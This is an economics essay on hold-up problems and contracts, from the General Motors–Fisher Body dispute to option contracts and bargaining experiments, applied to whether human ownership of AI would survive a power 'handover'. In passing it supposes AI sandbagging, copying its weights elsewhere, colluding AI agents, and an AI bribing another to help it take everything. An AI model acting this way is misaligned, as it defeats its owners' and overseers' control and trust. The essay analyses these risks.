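For decades, economists' standard example of ownership solving a hold-up problem was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, the car-body maker described in the first section. In 1919, when the companies signed their ten-year supply contract, General Motors paid $27.6 million for 60 percent of Fisher's shares. This stake gave it little control, as Coase (2000) described in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*. The shares went into a five-year voting trust that could act only if all four trustees agreed, and Fisher's side named two of them. Fisher's side also named five of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. General Motors bought the other 40 percent in 1926.

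Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, argued that the second purchase ended a hold-up. The contract set the price of a body at Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6 percent, so each extra dollar spent on wages or freight brought in $1.176. On Klein's account, Fisher exploited this by hiring workers instead of buying machines, and by refusing to build plants next to General Motors' plants.

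Coase found no evidence for either claim. Fisher also sold bodies to other carmakers, so it would have lost business by using wasteful methods. The Fisher brothers held senior positions at General Motors, which kept promoting them. In *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) counted 14 assembly plants that Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924, 12 near General Motors factories. Klein now argued that the contract had worked well until 1925, when Fisher refused to build a plant beside the Buick factory in Flint.

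Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, explained this refusal differently. Fisher's largest factory was in Detroit, 57 miles from Flint, and served other customers such as Chrysler. Since 1924 the brothers' pay had depended on General Motors' results, not Fisher's, so they had little to gain by overcharging. The voting trust had also expired by then, so Freeland thought General Motors could have used its majority to stop any abuse. Klein replied in 2009 that General Motors could not legally have voted its shares against the interests of minority shareholders.

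By that time, Klein had also added the 1922 hold-up over new plants, described in the first section. Brooks (2020), in *The holdup game*, was unconvinced because small plants far from Detroit would have weakened Fisher's position with other carmakers, giving it good reason to ask for compensation. Brooks had been Coase's research assistant and was not neutral, but the point is sound. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also rejected the hold-up story and said the companies trusted each other before the merger. According to Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006), they thought General Motors wanted to coordinate production and inventories better.

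The original story is wrong, and the remaining disagreement is partly about what separates hard bargaining from a hold-up. Coase called the quarrel over Flint a normal business dispute. Ownership settled it, since General Motors announced a plant in Flint within weeks of the merger and closed the Detroit factory the following year.

Freeland found much clearer evidence of a hold-up after the merger, when General Motors owned everything. The six brothers had lost their fortunes in the Depression and sold their 500,000 General Motors shares to pay their debts. In 1933 they demanded options on 200,000 shares at $40 each, expecting the price to rise. The next year they threatened to leave together. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, agreed to options on 100,000 shares. Lawyers advised that the company could not legally grant them, so senior executives of General Motors and its main shareholder,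 Du Pont, supplied them from their own shares. Most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

General Motors owned the factories and employed the workers, but the brothers had deliberately kept the body business separate, and after eight years nobody else at the company understood it well enough to run it. Sloan had allowed this in the hope of winning their loyalty. The merger had also driven other carmakers to make their own bodies, so few independent suppliers were left. General Motors then made the two eldest brothers retire, spread the options over three years to keep the others, and protected itself by taking over the division's management and learning the business.

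### Evidence from other industries

Studies of many firms are better evidence than one disputed case. Joskow's *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987), one of the coal studies mentioned in the first section, covered 277 contracts and found that more specific investments went with longer commitments. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001) found much the same in the Powder River Basin. Contracts were longer when a mine had made physically specific investments in its reserves or a utility had built generating units for a particular coal. But contracts were shorter when mines had built capacity for a particular buyer, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contracts also became shorter as a buyer and seller gained experience with each other.

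Firms choose their investments and their contracts together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. *Regulation and Contract Design* addresses this problem using the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which changed how American utilities bought coal for reasons unrelated to their existing contracts. It compares changes in an affected group with changes in a less affected one, and the results broadly support the theory.

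Other studies examine ownership rather than contract length. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reviewed studies of whether firms make an input or buy it, and found considerable support for the claim that specific investment leads firms to make it themselves. They warned that this evidence mostly tests the older theory of Williamson and Klein's group, in which integration simply reduces hold-up. Grossman and Hart's theory, in which integration can make investment worse, gives predictions that are more fragile and harder to test.

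Franchising may offer better evidence for the rule about who should own what. Lafontaine and Slade report that chains leave more outlets to independent owners where the local operator's effort matters more, and run more outlets themselves where the brand is worth more. They explain this through incentive pay rather than residual control, but note that the two theories often make similar predictions about whose contribution matters more.

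All of these firms operated under courts that protected property. The studies are good evidence that businesses exposed to hold-up want to own the assets involved, but they provide none about an asset that could leave its owner.

### Title, physical control and shares

Different ways of owning an AI would protect the owner from different parties. Legal title lets a company sue a rival that copies its model without permission. But title depends on courts, so it would stop restraining an AI at the handover. Grossman and Hart's definition covers only rights over an asset that the government or some other party "has not taken by force". Moore likewise notes that their model of power assumes a society with a legal structure. They intended to explain the boundaries of firms, and had no reason to consider an asset that could itself use force.

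Physical control is closer to Hart and Moore's power of exclusion. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it behaves. Whoever controls the weights and the chips can decide whether the model runs, without asking a court. If a new AI refused to cooperate and its owners could still get 60 percent of the value by running an older, more obedient model on the same chips, λ would be 0.6. If the new AI became twice as productive and the older model didn't improve, λ would fall to 0.3 and s would fall from 0.8 to 0.65. Owners can therefore lose protection as their AI improves, even if they keep perfect control of the hardware.

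Controlling the hardware is also not enough if the AI has copied its weights elsewhere. A yacht's owner can keep the chef off it because the yacht is in only one place, but a model may run on many machines at once. Its owners would have to control every copy, or at least every computer powerful enough to run one.

Hart and Moore recommended a single owner for assets that are useless apart, such as the galley and hull of a yacht. If different people own them, each can hold up everyone else. Weights and the chips that run them are similar, so a developer has a good commercial reason to own both. But separate owners might make it easier to keep control of an AI, because each would have a veto. If one company held the weights and another ran the data center, an AI that had deceived one might still need the other's cooperation. Separate ownership would make ordinary business slower and more expensive,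 and it would help only if the owners didn't rely on the same AI for advice.

Shares in a developer entitle their holders to some of its profits but may give them little control, a distinction Hart and Moore drew. In 1919, for example, General Motors owned most of Fisher Body but could not tell it what to do. Widely held shares, or a public fund that held shares for everyone, could still protect ordinary people if the owners of AI kept control of it and no longer needed anyone else's work. They wouldn't protect anyone from the AI itself, because shareholders' claim is on the company, which can pay them only while it can still collect what the AI earns.

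### Skills and effort that an owner cannot seize

Economists traditionally assume that nobody can own another person's human capital, meaning their knowledge, skills and willingness to work. Moore described Grossman and Hart's theory as a shift from the idea that an employer controls employees directly to the idea that it controls things they need. If workers need a machine, its owner has some influence over them. General Motors needed the Fisher brothers more than they needed its factories.

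An AI's owner owns some of what would be human capital in a person. General Motors could not copy Fred Fisher's knowledge of car bodies, but a developer can copy a model's weights, store them and train them further. An AI could not credibly threaten to leave with its expertise if its owners had a working copy. It could more credibly threaten to do bad work. It might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and its owners might not notice if the work was too difficult for them to judge. A stored copy wouldn't help much, because it would have the same goals and so perhaps the same reason to hold back.

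Hart and Moore's 1994 paper *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* considers an entrepreneur who borrows to buy equipment and later threatens to quit unless the lender accepts a smaller repayment. The lender can't force the entrepreneur to work, but can seize the equipment and sell it or find someone else to run it. Lenders who foresee this limit their loans to roughly what they could recover without the entrepreneur, so some worthwhile projects never get funding. A developer who pays for an AI's training and chips is in a similar position to the lender. The developer's security is what those assets would be worth if the AI didn't cooperate, which might be a small part of what the developer hoped to earn. That security is worth even less if the AI can prevent the developer from seizing the assets.

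Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that power also comes from access, the ability to use or work with a critical resource. An employer who lets someone work with a valuable machine gives that person the chance to specialize and become hard to replace, without giving up any ownership. Developers can control access too, for example by limiting which computers and records an AI may use. But a company that lets an AI run its software and accounts for years may no longer employ anyone who understands them, which would put the AI in a position similar to the one General Motors had let the Fisher brothers reach. The company could still revoke the AI's access, but doing so would stop the business.

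Klein argued in 1988 that a buyer can, in effect, own the human capital of a large organization, because its employees would find it too hard to coordinate to leave or slack off together. Six brothers did coordinate, perhaps because they were so few and so close. A large workforce of AI agents might collude at least as easily, since they could all be copies of one model with the same goals. Agents built by different developers might be safer, though they could also communicate and reach an agreement.

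### If ownership might not survive the handover

The objection to relying on ownership is that a title is worthless against a party that can ignore it. The example with λ at 0.6 shows how much this could matter. Let q be the probability that human ownership still works after the handover. If it does, the human investor gets 0.8 of the value. If it doesn't, λ is 0, and an equal split gives the investor 0.5. The expected share is therefore

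0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.3q.

If q is 0.25, the expected share is 0.575. The investor spends about 33, which creates a value of 115 and a net surplus of about 82. The surplus would be 96 with secure ownership and 75 with none, so most of the benefit of ownership is lost.

This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that humans can still bargain for half the value if their ownership fails. If they lose their bargaining power too, they get nothing when ownership fails, and their expected share is 0.8q. With q at 0.25, that share is 0.2, so the investor spends 4 and the net surplus is 36.

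| Probability q that ownership holds | Surplus if humans can still bargain for half | Surplus if humans otherwise get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 92.4 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 87.8 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 81.9 | 36 |
| 0 | 75 | 0 |

The last column better describes a complete handover. There, the owner's expected share falls below an ordinary non-owner's 0.5 when q is less than 0.625. An investor might then rather own nothing in a world where bargaining still works than own an AI that may stop recognizing their ownership.

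After the handover, q has to be the probability that the AI respects human ownership even though nobody can make it do so, not a measure of how well humans guard their data centers.

### Alignment as a deeper kind of integration

Alignment might succeed where legal ownership fails, because it would be a deeper form of integration that unites the two sides' interests as well as their assets. Grossman and Hart observed that ownership leaves the two firms' managers with separate interests, so they still have to bargain after a merger. The problem nearly disappears in a special case of their model where one manager can run both firms alone. A fully aligned AI would resemble this case.

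But integration takes away the other side's power to withhold an asset, whether or not that side wants to withhold it, while alignment leaves the power in place and removes the wish to use it. So a merger depends on courts or physical control to enforce it, whereas a truly aligned AI would need no enforcement. Alignment therefore also can't be bought the way a factory can. General Motors could read in the 1926 agreement what it owned, but developers have no comparable way to confirm what an AI wants.

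In 1924 General Motors replaced the Fisher brothers' share of Fisher Body's profits with a share in its own stock plan, and in 1926 it paid them mostly in its own stock. This gave them a strong interest in General Motors' success, and Freeland found no hold-up while it lasted. The hold-up came after they had lost their money and sold their shares. An AI's goals might not depend on its wealth, but its behavior could still change when its circumstances do. If it served its owners well only because they could retrain it or shut it down, its good conduct before the handover would be little evidence of what it would do afterward.

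Alignment also doesn't have to include respect for property. An AI that cared about human welfare might decide that today's shareholders should not own most of the world's wealth, and give the return on their investment to other people. That would repay humanity but not the owners. An AI might also respect every property right and still let people who own nothing starve. An AI that wanted to repay its investors could use property records to identify them, but the records would not make it want to repay them.

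Ownership is most useful before the handover. People who control an AI's weights and hardware can test it, retrain it, limit its access and delay giving it more power, all of which could raise q. In the theory, owning the AI this completely has a drawback, because a party that owns nothing has less reason to invest in the relationship and perhaps more reason to fight. Developers may also be unwilling to use their control if it would mean falling behind a rival. General Motors had the right to take over the management of Fisher Body from 1926, but did so only after the Fisher brothers threatened to leave.

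## Contracts designed to withstand renegotiation

The printer in the first section could have asked for a better contract instead of selling the press to the publisher. In the 1990s economists designed several contracts that would protect an investor even though both sides remained free to renegotiate them.

### Two meanings of "renegotiation-proof"

A contract is renegotiation-proof, in the strict sense, if the parties will have no joint reason to change its terms later. Suppose a contract obliges a factory to deliver 20 pumps and the customer turns out to need only 10. Both sides can gain by canceling the other 10 and sharing the saving, so the contract is not renegotiation-proof. Boukouras treats renegotiation-proofness as an extra constraint on contract design, because terms that everyone expects the parties to replace are not credible.

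In a looser sense, a contract is renegotiation-proof if it protects investment even if the parties renegotiate it. An order for 20 pumps can meet this looser definition while failing the strict test.

Parties could try to forbid changes to their contract, but courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, according to *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025). The paper cites a 1919 New York case in which Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Even a court willing to enforce the clause would need one of the parties to complain.

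The freedom to renegotiate weakens threats in particular. Kultti's *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2* gives the example of a banking crisis in which some participants knew that they would be rescued. A government may threaten to let reckless banks fail, but the threat doesn't deter anyone who expects a rescue. People who threatened to shut down a valuable AI if it broke its contract might have the same problem, because after a breach they might prefer worse terms to losing the AI.

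### A seller's option to deliver

In Hart and Moore's 1988 model, the court can see whether a trade took place but not who prevented it. A buyer who thinks the price too high can therefore refuse the goods and owe only what the contract requires when no trade occurs. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) assumes instead that the court can verify whether the seller delivered. Under its contract, the buyer owes a base payment either way and a further sum, the strike price, if the seller chooses to deliver.

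Suppose a seller can make a machine for 250, and an investment of i cuts that cost by 20√i. The buyer values the machine at 300. Without a contract, the two split the gains evenly, so the seller keeps half of any saving and invests 25 instead of the efficient 100, as in the first section. If a contract gives the seller the option to deliver the machine for 250, the seller keeps the whole saving and invests 100. The buyer gains nothing by threatening to refuse the machine, because the seller can deliver it and collect the 250. If the buyer wants a larger share of the gains, the seller can pay for the option in advance without changing its incentive to invest.

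The strike price is harder to choose if the buyer may turn out to have no use for the machine. A seller who has cut the cost to 50 could still threaten to deliver it, and the buyer would have to pay 200 to prevent this. Cutting the cost further would increase that payment even though the machine is never made, so a high strike price leads to too much investment. If the strike price is low, the seller's cost will often exceed it. The buyer then offers just enough to cover that cost, so the seller gains nothing from having reduced it and invests too little.

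The lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005) explain that some price in between leads the seller to invest the efficient amount, provided that the seller's best investment does not jump as the price rises. The buyer's payment depends on the seller's cost and not on the buyer's own investment, so the buyer keeps every gain from that investment and also invests efficiently.

### Fixed quantities and breach remedies

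A simpler contract fixes a quantity and a price and leaves the rest to the courts. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) found that it can work just as well when only one party invests, even though the parties will nearly always renegotiate the quantity.

Suppose the pump customer needs 30 pumps in a good year and 10 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The factory can spend i in advance to cut the cost of each pump by √i. The customer needs 20 pumps on average, so the expected saving is 20√i and the efficient investment is again 100. The contract is for 20 pumps, at a price high enough that the factory would go to court to enforce it. The court will order specific performance, meaning that each side must do exactly what it agreed to.

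In a good year, the factory gets the full saving on the 20 pumps in the contract but has to bargain over the other ten. With an even split, it gets half the saving on those, so it makes 30 pumps but earns the equivalent of the full saving on only 25. Edlin and Reichelstein call the share it loses a hold-up tax.

In a bad year, the factory could insist on delivering all 20 pumps, so the customer pays it to cancel 10. Lower production costs reduce what the two sides save by canceling, and the factory bears half of that reduction. It therefore earns a return on 15 pumps while making only 10. Edlin and Reichelstein call the excess a breach subsidy. Here the tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the factory earns a return on 20 pumps on average and invests 100.

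Courts more often award expectation damages. The customer may then cancel ten pumps without the factory's consent but must pay the profit the factory would have made on them. The factory can't increase the damages by making the pumps anyway. In 1929 an American court held that a company that kept building a bridge after the county canceled the contract could recover only what it would have lost by stopping. But in a bad year the factory still keeps the full saving on all 20 pumps, which makes the subsidy larger.

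| Pumps in the contract | Investment under specific performance | Investment under expectation damages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 56 | 56 |
| 20 | 100 | 127 |
| 30 | 156 | 225 |

Under expectation damages, the right order is about 17 pumps, but that number depends on bargaining power, which is hard to predict. Under specific performance, the right order is 20 however the parties split the gains from renegotiating. If the factory could get only a tenth of those gains, it would earn a return on 21 pumps in a good year and 19 in a bad one, which still averages 20. A court also needs less information to enforce specific performance. It has to observe only delivery and payment, whereas to set expectation damages it has to estimate the injured party's costs or losses.

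If both sides invest, specific performance can still work, as long as their investments don't affect each other's value. Expectation damages generally can't, because they insure the victim of a breach but don't subsidize the breaching party.

### Controlling the bargaining

*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) proposes a contract that governs its own renegotiation by setting the terms that apply if talks fail and giving one side all the bargaining power. Suppose the pump customer has all the power and the default order is 20 pumps. The factory then gets exactly what it would have earned from that order, which is the saving on 20 pumps every year, so it invests 100. The customer gets everything else, and therefore also has the right incentive to invest.

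A contract can strengthen one side's position in a renegotiation by making delay expensive for the other. In the standard theory of bargaining, the two sides take turns making offers, and the side that loses more by waiting concedes more. For example, the contract might require the factory to leave a deposit that it gets back without interest once the two sides agree. With interest rates at 5 percent, a deposit of $1 million would cost the factory about $137 a day, and a large enough deposit would make holding out pointless.

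Schmitz's survey raises a serious doubt about this approach. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is powerful only if a refusal ends the talks, even though both sides would then gain by reopening them. Parties who could commit to forgoing that gain could presumably also commit never to renegotiate, so they wouldn't need this approach.

### An option the buyer can let lapse

All these contracts protect someone who invests to reduce their own costs, but they do much less for someone whose investment benefits the other side. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* illustrates this with a small game that uses numbers from a laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

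A seller can adapt a product for one buyer at a cost of 8. This raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22, and nobody else would pay anything for it. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but a court can't verify this. Without a contract, the buyer names the price and offers almost nothing either way, so the seller would lose 8 by adapting. A fixed price of 15 doesn't help, because the seller would collect it without adapting, and the buyer won't agree to pay 15 for something worth 10.

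Now suppose the buyer has an option to buy at 15, and the two can never trade on any other terms. The buyer won't pay 15 for an unadapted product worth 10, but will pay it for an adapted one worth 22. The seller therefore earns 15 − 8 = 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts.

If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, the protection disappears. Using the option on an adapted product would give the buyer 7. Letting it lapse and offering close to zero would give the buyer nearly 22, because the seller has already spent the 8 and will accept whatever the buyer offers. The seller expects this, so doesn't adapt the product.

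| Contract | Does the seller adapt? | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed price of 15 | No, since the buyer won't sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option at 15, no new offers | Yes | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Option at 15, new offers allowed | No | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The buyer gets only 7 from the firm option but 10 from the one that can lapse, so a buyer might not agree to the firm one. The seller could solve this by paying the buyer 5 in advance, which would leave the seller with 2 and the buyer with 12, each 2 better off than without a contract. But the seller would be foolish to pay if the buyer could escape the restriction later. This prediction assumes that players care only about money, but people often adapt anyway.

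Some economists doubt that the buyer's maneuver would work even between such players. In *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2004) examined bargaining in which the buyer proposes something inefficient to get a better deal, and argued for a model in which a buyer's option is enough to secure efficient investment. In the game above, the maneuver works only if the option expires before the seller has to answer. If the option were still open when the seller rejected the low offer, the buyer would rather use it and gain 7 than walk away with nothing, so the seller could safely hold out for 15.

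### When the benefit goes to the other party

Adapting the product is a cooperative investment, because its direct benefit goes to the buyer. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, showed that if an investment is sufficiently cooperative and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, they can do no better with a contract than by bargaining afterward without one.

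The pump factory illustrates why. Suppose the customer always needs 20 pumps, and the factory's spending makes each pump worth √i more to the customer instead of √i cheaper to make. With no contract and an even split, the factory gets half of the extra 20√i and invests 25. If a contract fixes the price of ten pumps, the customer gets those ten at that price however good they are. The factory can bargain only over the improvement in the other ten, so it invests about 6. If the contract covers all 20, it invests nothing. The contract protected the factory's return when the investment cut its own costs, but here it gives the customer more of the return.

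Che and Hausch's result covers far more elaborate contracts than this one. According to Schmitz's survey, the result holds because the seller's effort can improve only the buyer's disagreement payoff, so the parties can do no better than to have no contract, which makes that payoff independent of the effort. The factory still invests 25 without a contract, but only because it has half the bargaining power.

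The result depends on how the parties bargain and what they know. Schmitz notes that a contract can still secure efficient investment if renegotiation gives the whole gain to one side and only one side invests. In *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, Vercammen changed the assumption about what the two sides know and found that contracts are generally valuable.

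### Is building a capable AI a cooperative investment?

*Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an agent who invests in an asset that would be worth more in a principal's hands. The investment increases the value the principal can take in renegotiation, but it can also raise what the asset is worth to the agent, which strengthens the agent's position if the talks fail. Option contracts secure efficient investment whenever this strengthening outweighs the danger of hold-up. For AI, the corresponding question is whether more spending improves what people could secure without the AI's cooperation.

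Some of humanity's investment in AI would keep its value even if the AI stopped cooperating. If an AI helps to discover a medicine and people learn to make it themselves, they can go on making it without the AI. People would also keep the chips they still control and what researchers have learned. These investments raise humanity's disagreement payoff, which is what people would get if bargaining with the AI failed, and ordinary contracts can protect them while courts still work.

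By contrast, spending that makes the AI itself more capable directly benefits the AI if it pursues goals of its own and can bargain over them. The AI is also in a stronger position than the pump customer, who gains nothing from the improvement until the factory delivers. The AI already has its new abilities, so the spending may raise what it can get if the talks fail.

Suppose a dollar of spending adds $2 to what people and an AI can produce together, and $1.60 to what the AI can produce alone. Only 40 cents of the gain depends on cooperation, so people get 20 cents if the two sides split that part evenly. If the stronger AI also competes for resources and reduces what people could secure alone by 50 cents, people end up 5 cents worse off, before counting the dollar they spent.

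Building a more capable AI looks like a strongly cooperative investment when the AI's goals conflict with its owners', and it becomes more so as people lose control over how the AI uses its abilities. An AI without conflicting goals is a tool that doesn't benefit from its own capability, but in that case its owners face no one who could hold them up.

If so, an early agreement with the AI about how to divide later gains might get people little more than they could get by bargaining later, even with a working court. People would probably be better protected if they spent some of the money on things they could use without the AI, such as factories that human workers can still run.

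### Can a clever mechanism replace the missing terms?

The contracts discussed so far leave out facts that both parties know but can't prove. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that contracts can cover these facts, because a well-designed procedure can make the parties reveal them to a court. This challenged Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, which relies on contracts having gaps. If parties can fill the gaps easily, it matters much less who holds the residual control rights.

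Schmitz's survey describes a crude version of such a procedure. Each side reports both the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. If the reports match and the reported valuation covers the cost, they trade at that valuation. If the reports differ, there is no trade and no payment. Neither side gains by lying if the other tells the truth, and the seller invests efficiently because the seller gets the whole surplus. But the procedure also accepts lies that match. In 1988 John Moore and Rafael Repullo described procedures without this weakness.

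*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory test of one such contract. A product is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, and they want the price to be 35 if it is worth 70 and 10 if it is worth 20.

1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller doesn't object, the buyer pays 35 or 10 accordingly.
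2. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party and gets a new offer. The new price is 75 after "high" and 25 after "low".
3. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller receives the price and also the fine. If the buyer rejects it, the seller pays a fine of 25 as well, and the third party destroys the product.

Suppose the product is worth 70 and the buyer announces "low". Without a challenge, the buyer would gain 60. After a challenge, the buyer does best to accept the new price of 25, which leaves 70 − 25 − 25 = 20. The seller will challenge, because doing so earns 50 instead of 10. The buyer would therefore do better to tell the truth and gain 35. If the product is worth 20, the buyer will reject a price of 25, so a seller who challenged a truthful announcement would lose 25 instead of earning 10.

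People handled the later steps almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of truthful announcements. But buyers with a high-value product still lied more than 30 percent of the time. Many feared that the seller would challenge even a truthful announcement, which would cost them 25. With these payoffs, a buyer should lie if the chance of being challenged for telling the truth is more than one in four, even if the seller is certain to challenge a lie. Most of the buyers who told the truth also expected to earn more by lying, so some of the truth-telling credited to the mechanism seems to have come from the buyers' own honesty.

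Lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points when each side's information about the product was correct only 90 or 95 percent of the time, and it didn't decline with experience. Lying was about as common when the information was 99 percent correct as when it was 95 percent correct. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues also tried a version in which sellers couldn't challenge an announcement of "high". This greatly reduced lying when the information was perfect, but not when it contained errors. They think such problems help explain why businesses don't use these mechanisms and why ownership still matters.

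Ilya Segal, and separately Oliver Hart and John Moore, replied to Maskin and Tirole on theoretical grounds in 1999. Under the mechanism, the third party destroys the product if the buyer rejects the new offer. Both sides would rather trade it, so they have every reason to agree on a price before that happens. According to Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, Segal, like Hart and Moore, found that contracts may achieve nothing if the parties can renegotiate and the environment is complex enough. Complex here means that any of a great many products might turn out to be the right one to trade. With a hundred equally likely candidates, a contract that names one in advance will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

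Evans answered that a simple contract can still work. After the investments are made, one side, say the buyer, chooses the product and price, and the seller gets an option to accept that never expires. If both have invested properly and the buyer sets fair terms, the seller accepts at once. If the buyer has invested too little or abuses this authority, the seller holds out for a new deal, much as employees might go on strike. Evans showed that accepting at once and holding out can both be rational, so the parties can let their later behavior depend on what each did earlier. One of them may also have to post a bond. But the parties could also settle into ignoring past conduct, and then the contract would lose its effect.

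The dispute now seems to be more about whether people can commit to a contract than about how completely they can write it. Maskin and Tirole made a good case that people can get around gaps in a contract if they are bound by what they sign. Their critics showed that this may be worth little if people can later agree to drop the threats the mechanism depends on. The experiments also show that people may distrust a mechanism even when its incentives are right.

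### Who would enforce the original terms?

Each device needs an outsider who will carry out the original terms when one side would rather not.

| Device | What the outsider must observe | What the outsider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's option to deliver | Whether the seller delivered | Collect the strike price |
| Fixed quantity, specific performance | Delivery and payment | Order both sides to perform |
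| Fixed quantity, expectation damages | The victim's costs or losses | Set and collect damages |
| Control of the bargaining | Default trade and delay | Impose the default, hold the deposit |
| Challenge mechanism | Announcements and challenges | Collect fines, destroy the product |
| Authority and a lasting option | Which product the parties traded | Collect payments, hold any bond |

Renegotiation also depends on an outsider who can enforce the contract. The old terms stay in force until both sides agree to new ones, so the investor can refuse a change. The pump factory can demand payment for canceling ten pumps only because a court would otherwise make the customer take them. After a handover, an AI that wanted different terms wouldn't need anyone's consent. A contract that was renegotiation-proof in either sense would then protect nobody, because the AI could ignore the old terms without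 negotiating new ones.

Contracts could still help by requiring that people receive their return before the handover, but this protects only what they have already consumed or can keep out of the AI's reach.

Software might do some of a court's work. Attar and colleagues studied an employer who pays a worker partly by results. Once the worker has made the effort, both would gain from switching to a fixed wage, because the worker dislikes risk, but a worker who expects the switch has less reason to make the effort. In their mechanism, the worker secretly reports any new offer before answering it. The mechanism then randomly improves or worsens the original terms and tells only the worker which. The worker accepts the new offer only if the original terms have become worse, which makes new offers too expensive for the employer to bother making. Attar and colleagues show that smart contracts,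 programs that run on a public blockchain, could operate the mechanism without a trusted third party.

A smart contract can pay out digital money that it already holds, so it could hold a bond that an AI posted before the handover, but it couldn't make the AI supply food or electricity. It would also work only while enough computers ran it correctly, and an AI that had taken over most of the world's computers could presumably stop them. Even an intact bond would influence the AI only if it still wanted the money.

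As Mohseni noted, the remaining candidates for enforcing the contract are a constraint inside the AI, which would make enforcement depend on alignment, and another AI powerful enough to act as a court. The second AI would need a reason to side with people. Suppose the humans' agreed share is worth 20, and the first AI offers the second 10 to stand aside while the first takes everything. People could offer the second AI 11 to enforce the contract and keep 9, but they would then need someone to stop it from taking the 9 as well.

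## How people and AI agents behave in hold-up experiments

The models in the earlier sections assume that each side takes whatever it can get, so terms that nobody enforces have no effect. But in laboratory experiments, people often invest without protection, share gains they could have kept, and honor prices they could have escaped. Whatever causes this behavior doesn't depend on a court, so if it were also present in an AI, it might still protect humans after the handover.

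### Investing on trust

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) had students at the Stockholm School of Economics play a hold-up game. One student, the seller, could spend 60 Swedish kronor (a little over $7) to create 100 kronor. The other student, the buyer, then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller rejected the proposal, the 100 disappeared. Each pair played once and anonymously. A buyer who cared only about money would offer next to nothing, so in theory no seller should invest.

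Of the 40 sellers, 14 invested. The buyers' most common offer was 80 kronor, which repays the seller's investment of 60 and splits the remaining 40 evenly. But the average offer was only about 49, and investors lost around 13 kronor each, though with only 14 investors this could be chance. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001) also found more investment than theory predicts. The other party treated a large investment as fair behavior that deserved a reward, and investors expected this.

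Results depend heavily on how the parties bargain. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had both sides make their demands at the same time. When neither side could send messages, few people invested, and those who did often failed to reach an agreement.

The other party's alternatives should also matter. Suppose a seller's investment raises the value of a deal from 100 to 120, and the buyer could get 70 elsewhere. An even split would give the buyer at most 60, so the seller has to offer 70 and keeps the rest. Investing then raises the seller's share from 30 to 50, the full extra 20. If the buyer could get only 40 elsewhere, an even split would be better for the buyer than leaving, and the seller would keep only half of the extra 20. Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004), in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle*, found that bargaining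 positions mattered less than this reasoning predicts. Investment fell short of the efficient level even when the buyer's alternative was good enough to set the price, and hold-up did less harm than predicted when it wasn't.

### Promises and threats

In other pairs, Ellingsen and Johannesson let one student send the other a written message. Buyers wrote before the seller decided whether to invest, and sellers wrote when they announced their decision.

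| | No messages | Buyer writes | Seller writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Sellers who invested | 35% | 53% | 64% |
| Average offer (kronor) | 49 | 70 | 63 |
| Investor's average profit (kronor) | −13 | +9 | −6 |

More sellers invested when either side could send messages, though only the increase with sellers' messages was statistically significant. Buyers kept their promises far more reliably than sellers carried out their threats. Ten sellers invested after the buyer had explicitly promised them 70 or 80, and all ten buyers kept their word. Nine sellers threatened to reject anything less than the split they had suggested. Five of the buyers offered less anyway, and only one of those five sellers carried out the threat. Another of the five had threatened to refuse anything under 80 but accepted 30.

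Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by supposing that people dislike both unequal outcomes and breaking their word. A seller who rejects an offer of 50 kronor loses 60 while the buyer gets nothing, and one who accepts it loses 10 while the buyer gains 50. The gap is 60 either way, so rejecting the offer costs the seller 50 kronor without making the outcome fairer. But a buyer who pays less than a promised 80 both breaks their word and makes the outcome less fair.

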